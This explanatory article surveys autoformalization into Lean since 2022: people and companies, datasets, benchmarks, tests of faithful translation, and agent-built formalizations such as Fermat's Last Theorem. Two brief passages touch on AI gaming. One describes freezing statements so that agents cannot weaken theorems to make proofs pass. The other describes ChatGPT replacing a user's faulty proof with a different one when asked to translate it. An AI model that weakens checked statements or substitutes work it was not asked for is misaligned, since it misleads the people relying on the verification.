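The finished model solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9% with 8,192. On PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition, it solved 49 of 658. The earlier setup with two separate models had solved 90.2% of the miniF2F validation problems. The team had used those problems in training, so this is not an independent test, but it suggests that a good general model and a small prover can solve many problems with outlines alone.

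Ren and colleagues train on machine-translated problems but do not cite the May 2022 paper. They cite later work for this practice, including the first DeepSeek-Prover. That prover's translator was trained on Jiang's dataset, and Wu's co-author Wenda Li helped develop the prover. Li is not an author of the second version.

### Formalizing whole papers

Competition problems have short proofs, but a research paper may need thousands of lines of Lean, which makes a good outline much harder to write. *LeanMarathon* (2026) compares a system of the same name with Aristotle on two such papers. Aristotle received both papers and the theorems to prove. It worked on the first for 40 hours and produced 751 lines with two gaps, at the two deepest steps of the argument. For the second, it produced 24 lines and left the only theorem unproved. LeanMarathon completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines, although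 an earlier version had stalled on the first with 26 gaps left after almost 13,000 lines. The comparison comes from a competitor and covers only two papers.

Aristotle's output for the second paper included a note that a Lean version of the proof already existed. It came from Math, Inc., a company that specializes in autoformalization. The company's agent, Gauss, first attracted attention in September 2025 with a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given number and limits the error. According to Math, Inc., the Lean proof has about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. Gauss wrote most of them within weeks, with "targeted human scaffolding".

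When a step was too big for Gauss, a mathematician broke it up by adding intermediate statements. On the hardest parts of the theorem, people were therefore still doing some of the sketching that *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* had assigned to a language model.

Gauss then formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in dimensions 8 and 24, the higher-dimensional versions of the Kepler conjecture, in roughly 200,000 lines. A group that included Sidharth Hariharan, now a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already started a project to formalize sphere packing. In *Why we invested in Math Inc*, Hack VC writes that Gauss did the work "autonomously", which leaves out that earlier effort. Hariharan told Scientific American that Math, Inc. got in touch and in the fall of 2025 shared formal proofs of smaller parts of the project. "Then the communication stopped," he said, and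 his group did not know whether the company was still working on it. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said the team was too small to improve Gauss and work on Hariharan's project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss.

The dispute is partly about manners, but it also affects how much credit Gauss deserves. A human project of this kind normally includes a detailed plan of definitions and lemmas, and an agent that can use such a plan has an easier task than one that starts from a published paper.

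Math, Inc. is connected to the 2022 work through its co-founder Jesse Han. He co-wrote two papers on language models and theorem proving with Wu in 2021, one of them also with Jiang and Li, and he helped create miniF2F. He therefore very likely knew the sketch method well, but that doesn't make it very likely that Gauss is built on it.

### Where the authors went

Wu and Szegedy left Google to join the 2023 founding team of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Szegedy left xAI in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). By September he was chief scientist at Morph Labs and still working on autoformalization, as he explained in TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). The website of AletheAI, a newer company, now lists him as co-founder and chief executive, alongside the physicist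 Michael Douglas.

Wu led xAI's reasoning team, according to Fortune. His work there focused on mathematics and machine reasoning, and he helped develop the chatbot Grok, according to Free Press Journal's *xAI Co-Founder Tony Yuhuai Wu Reportedly Buys ₹670 Crore California Mansion* (2026). He left in February 2026, shortly after SpaceX bought the company, and wrote that it was "time for my next chapter". The newspaper's August profile mentions no new employer.

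Lample and Lacroix left Meta in 2023 and founded the French company Mistral with Arthur Mensch. Jiang joined them and is the first author of the paper on Mistral 7B, the company's first model. Mistral has since released Leanstral, a model for work in Lean. Lample, Lacroix and Jiang had co-written *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, so the company had the knowledge to use proof sketches. But working at Mistral is not evidence that Jiang or anyone else worked on Leanstral.

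Axiom, another mathematics start-up, has no such connection among its leaders. VnExpress' *Building math AI startup* reports that Carina Hong left Stanford to run it and that her first hire was Shubho Sengupta, an AI scientist at Meta who became chief technology officer. Neither co-wrote the 2022 papers. Lample and Lacroix also worked at Meta, but the company is far too large for that to be much evidence of a connection.

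## How have translation and its tests changed since 2022?

In 2022, Wu and his colleagues could translate short competition problems, but they thought formalizing whole theories would require new research ideas. By the fall of 2026, AI agents were formalizing research papers in about two days each and had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Progress in checking translations has been slower. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means the same as the original, and in one 2026 test on advanced mathematics, more than four fifths of the machine translations it accepted were wrong.

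### How later papers use the 2022 result

Researchers often cite the May 2022 paper for its 25.3% success rate. In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Yifan Wu and colleagues (2024) give this figure as evidence that language models can translate school-level mathematics, then show where GPT-4 still fails. Albert Jiang, Wenda Li and Mateja Jamnik used the same figure as a baseline for translation models they trained.

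Outside mathematics, researchers cite the paper for its method. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) credit it and a 2023 paper with the idea of having a language model translate a problem and a logic program do the deduction. Some of their problems come from the American law school admission test. GPT-4 drafts several plans for each question and turns each plan into a program. The system discards any program that allows no answer or more than one, then takes a majority vote among the rest. It answered 78.4% of the law school questions correctly, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier translation system using GPT-4. Discarding programs works because each question has exactly one right answer, which provides a check that isn't available for most theorems.

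Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, reviewed 81 papers on translating ordinary language into formal languages. They trace the word "autoformalization" to 2018, so Wu's team did not coin it in their 2022 paper. They list that paper with three others as examples of growing interest in using deep learning for the task. All 32 of the reviewed papers on proof assistants use the word "autoformalization", but only 8 of the 30 on logical inference and none of the 16 on planning do. Weng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, cite the 2022 paper for the idea that formal translation could help verify what language models write.

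Citations like these show only that the paper is well known. The dataset that Jiang, Li and Jamnik built is better evidence that later researchers needed the paper.

### Training on translated libraries

Jiang, Li and Jamnik built that dataset, MMA, for *Multi-language Diversity Benefits Autoformalization* (2024). They followed the 2022 suggestion to make training pairs by translating formal libraries into English. GPT-4 translated 244,238 statements from Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and 88,536 from Mathlib, for about $3,500. DeepSeek later trained its first translator on MMA.

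They checked 200 of the pairs by hand and found 74% of the English versions completely correct (81 of 100 for Isabelle and 67 of 100 for Lean). The most common error was mistaking one concept for another. In one lemma, GPT-4 took the type `eint` to mean the integers with both plus and minus infinity added, but the theory adds only plus infinity.

The three researchers argued that MMA should be very useful, since translations that were only 25.3% correct had already helped a prover. The comparison is loose because the 2022 prover learned only from proofs that Isabelle had accepted, while no program had checked that the two halves of an MMA pair matched. However, the formal half always comes from a real library, so a translator trained on MMA may be given faulty English as input, but its target output is always genuine Isabelle or Lean.

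They then trained two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA 33B, and had two experts rate how much work each translation would take to fix, without knowing which model had written it. After training on both formal languages, Mistral produced statements that needed little or no correction in 29% of cases for Isabelle and 31% for Lean. LLaMA's figures were 18% and 16%. Without the training, neither model produced any such statements. Mistral's results are not directly comparable with the 25.3% from 2022, because the problems were harder, the standard was looser and Mistral was far smaller than Codex.

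Training on both languages also worked better than training on one, even though the models saw fewer examples of each. Mistral scored 20% when trained only on Isabelle and 26% when trained only on Lean. Across both models, the advantage of training on both languages is clearer for Isabelle than for Lean, where the margins of error overlap.

On miniF2F problems, Isabelle accepted 36% of the statements from the models trained only on Isabelle, against 24% from those trained on both languages. The experts still preferred the statements from the models trained on both. Isabelle accepts statements that never specify what kind of object a variable is, and the Isabelle-only models wrote many of these.

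### Accepted but wrong

A small example shows how Lean can accept a wrong translation. Suppose a textbook says that if you subtract b from a and then add b again, you get a back:

(a − b) + b = a.

A translator might write the textbook statement (a − b) + b = a in Lean with a and b declared as natural numbers. Lean would accept the statement as well formed, but it would be false, although the textbook's version is true. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. If a is 3 and b is 5, then a − b is 0, and adding b gives 5 instead of 3. Declaring a and b as integers fixes the error. The same rule can also make a false claim provable, such as 3 − 5 = 0.

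In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks and found several cases of this kind, as well as contradictory and missing assumptions. The formal version of one problem left out the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional, without which the result fails. Such errors can distort the published scores that researchers use to measure progress.

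### Tests of faithful translation

Mensfelt and colleagues distinguish what it means for two texts to be equivalent from a test that a computer can run to approximate equivalence. Early researchers checked translations by hand and with BLEU, which scores how many runs of words a translation shares with a reference version. BLEU can give a correct translation a low score because two correct statements can share few words. It can also give a wrong translation a high score, since changing a single symbol can reverse a statement's meaning.

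In a test of logical equivalence, an automated prover tries to derive each of two formal statements from the other. Li and colleagues used this test to choose among several translations of the same problem. In one of their examples, the problem is to multiply 0.666… by 6, and the answer is 4. In four attempts, GPT-4 wrote the recurring decimal as 0.66, 2/3, 2/3 and 0.6666. The first and last statements are false because the products are 3.96 and 3.9996, not 4. The two versions with 2/3 agree, and the method favors the largest group of translations that agree.

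But "4 = 4" is also logically equivalent to the correct version, even though it contains nothing of the original problem. The test can also reject a good translation, because the prover may fail to prove that two correct statements are equivalent when they are written differently.

In back-translation, a model turns the formal statement back into English, and a program measures how similar the result is to the original. This catches "4 = 4", but it too misses some errors. Isabelle has different symbols for different kinds of powers, and the model translates each of them as "power", so the test can't detect when the wrong one was used. Omitting a small but important word, such as "smallest", may also barely change the similarity score.

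*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several tests with the judgment of two experts on Lean-accepted machine translations of postgraduate and research-level theorems. One test, BEq+, checks for logical equivalence with a reference translation. Another uses three votes from each of three language models. SA-Pass is the team's own test.

| Test | Share of accepted translations that were faithful | Share of faithful translations accepted |
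|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts it | 17.8% | 100% |
| BLEU | 23.4% | 67.4% |
| Vote by language models | 23.5% | 9.3% |
| BEq+ | 40.0% | 18.6% |
| SA-Pass | 100% | 93.0% |

Han and colleagues also report how often each test agreed with the experts, but these figures make some tests look better than they are. Only 17.8% of the translations were faithful, so a test that rejected everything would have agreed about 82% of the time. The models' vote agreed 78.5% of the time and BEq+ 80.6%. The models did much better on translations of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises, accepting 88.9% of the faithful ones. Their weakness is therefore probably long statements that depend on several new definitions.

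SA-Pass breaks the intended theorem T into simpler consequences, called shadows, that together are equivalent to it. If T says that A implies both B and C, the shadows could be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. A translation that drops a conclusion fails the first check, and one that adds a conclusion fails the second.

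The checks use short proofs written in advance, most of which simply apply one statement to get the other. Such a proof fails if the translation is about something else, which helps rule out translations like "4 = 4" even though, in pure logic, this is the same as testing for equivalence with T.

SA-Pass requires someone to first write a correct formal version of each theorem, so it suits benchmarks but cannot check a translation of new mathematics. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, says that checking whether informal and formal versions correspond is still "a fundamental challenge".

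Expert review remains the standard way to check translations, but experts are slow and can make mistakes. At least one of the 38 translations judged "perfect" in 2022 was wrong. For *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of research in theoretical computer science, experts had to revise 31% of the formal theorem statements but only 15% of the formal proofs, which suggests they are needed most for the statements.

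Even a faithful formal statement with a valid formal proof does not show that the original written proof was correct. In an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of a true theorem and asked it to translate that argument into Lean. ChatGPT returned a different, correct proof, which Lean accepted. Repairing a faulty draft was an advantage in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, where the aim was to prove the theorem, but it is a serious fault when the aim is to check someone's work.

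### Benchmarks after miniF2F

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (October 2022) added informal statements and proofs to the miniF2F benchmark and corrected some of its formal statements, so others could use it to test translation as well as proving. Some errors remained, and *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) presents new versions in which people checked every informal statement against its formal counterpart. Leading provers did worse on problems that earlier formalizers had made too easy, and better on ones that errors had made impossible to prove.

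By then miniF2F was nearly solved, and researchers had turned to PutnamBench, where provers improved just as quickly. On the January 2026 leaderboard, reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 47 of 672 problems, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 329, and Seed-Prover's successor 581. Aleph Prover, from Logical Intelligence, had solved 668, at an average cost of $68 per problem. In June 2026, *Beyond the Library* (2026) reported that another system, Theo, had solved all 32 problems in a random sample.

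Both benchmarks supply the formal statement, and their problems mostly use concepts that Mathlib already defines, while research mathematics often needs concepts that Mathlib lacks. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 341 theorems that go beyond Mathlib, taken from 24 advanced sources, mostly university courses. Experts wrote and checked the formal statements. The AI system must supply the proof and any missing definitions and lemmas, and can spend up to $200 per task.

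OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed 281 of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 211 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 201. Fifty-nine tasks were not completed by any of the nine models tested. In Astra's solutions, 94% of the proof code was in supporting material rather than the proof of the target theorem, so the benchmark does measure theory building, though it does not measure the translation of statements.

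Two of the team's experiments help explain what has changed since 2022. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 163 when it could run Lean and revise its work, but only 6 when it had to answer in one attempt, as Codex always did.

In the other experiment, the researchers took away the textbook, including its informal proofs. Opus 5 went from 204 completed tasks to 200 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 136 to 133, differences that could be due to chance. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, removing the informal proof had lowered the success rate by 5.3 percentage points. Arnal and colleagues think current models have enough mathematical knowledge to complete the tasks without the book. If so, supplying a written proof helps less than it did in 2022, though the models may still draft their own.

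### From single statements to whole theories

Several researchers have argued that translating isolated statements is the wrong goal. Min, He and colleagues, in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, point out that many theorems cannot be stated until someone has formalized the definitions and lemmas they depend on. In June 2026, *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* still described this larger task as "largely unsolved", while presenting an 85,000-line Lean version of nearly a whole textbook.

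By October, Armstrong (2026) was reporting much larger projects in *Autoformalization is now very easy*. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University in Paris, and his collaborators had formalized several research papers in two to three weeks. One was his own 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. Another project, a well-known theorem on the equations of fluid flow, took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines.

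Armstrong uses ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT. One agent directs up to 12 others. It first has them outline the proof, then maps which statements depend on which. The agents write the most important statements in Lean and freeze them, so that no agent can later make a theorem easier by changing its statement. Freezing also limits the risk of mistranslation to a list of statements that a person can read, and the paper's author is the best person to check them. The outline resembles a proof sketch on a much larger scale, but that alone is not evidence that Armstrong took the idea from the 2022 work.

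The largest project so far is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and has no gaps. The work ran from August 7 to 17, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

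The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of all the theorem statements and describes each one in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it. Human input on the mathematics was limited to occasional instructions about what to do first.

Faithful translation was less of an obstacle here than the scale suggests. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the theorem, and a program confirmed that Claude had proved exactly that statement. Even if an agent had defined an intermediate concept wrongly, the final theorem would still be true, because Lean had checked every step leading to it.

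Wrong or awkward definitions matter more to anyone who wants to build on the work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, told Anthropic that such output is now "robust enough to be built upon". *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a less favorable expert review, which found that Claude repaired individual proofs well but wrote poor definitions.

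*AIProver* also has some of the best data on how often agents correctly translate both a theorem and its proof. Jana and colleagues tested 771 theorems with long proofs, most of them from the library of the older proof assistant Mizar, and gave each system four attempts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced a file that Lean accepted for 92.2% of the theorems, but a complete proof of the right theorem for only 41.9%. AIProver, which the team built on Mistral's Leanstral, reached 36.7%. Claude Code reached 79.8% when it used AIProver as a specialist assistant.

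These rates depend on language models, which did badly as judges in Han and colleagues' comparison. To make their test stricter, Jana and colleagues had two models each compare the Lean version with the original in two ways, and counted a translation only if it passed all four. The English texts may also have been easier to translate than real papers, because a model had written most of them from formal Mizar proofs.

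Claude Code with another assistant, Numina-Lean-Agent, scored 72.5% in Jana and colleagues' test, where it ran on a newer Claude model, but 11.2% on *SHADOWBENCH*. The newer model accounts for some of the gap. With a third assistant, OpenGauss, changing from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 raised the score from 27.4% to 54.3%. The rest of the gap probably comes from different problems, the four attempts and different standards of judging, so neither figure is a general success rate for current systems.

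Jana and colleagues also made faithfulness part of AIProver's training. An unfinished proof of the right theorem earned a reward of 0.50, while a complete proof of the wrong theorem earned only 0.30. Wu's loop and AlphaProof had each trained a prover without such a rule.
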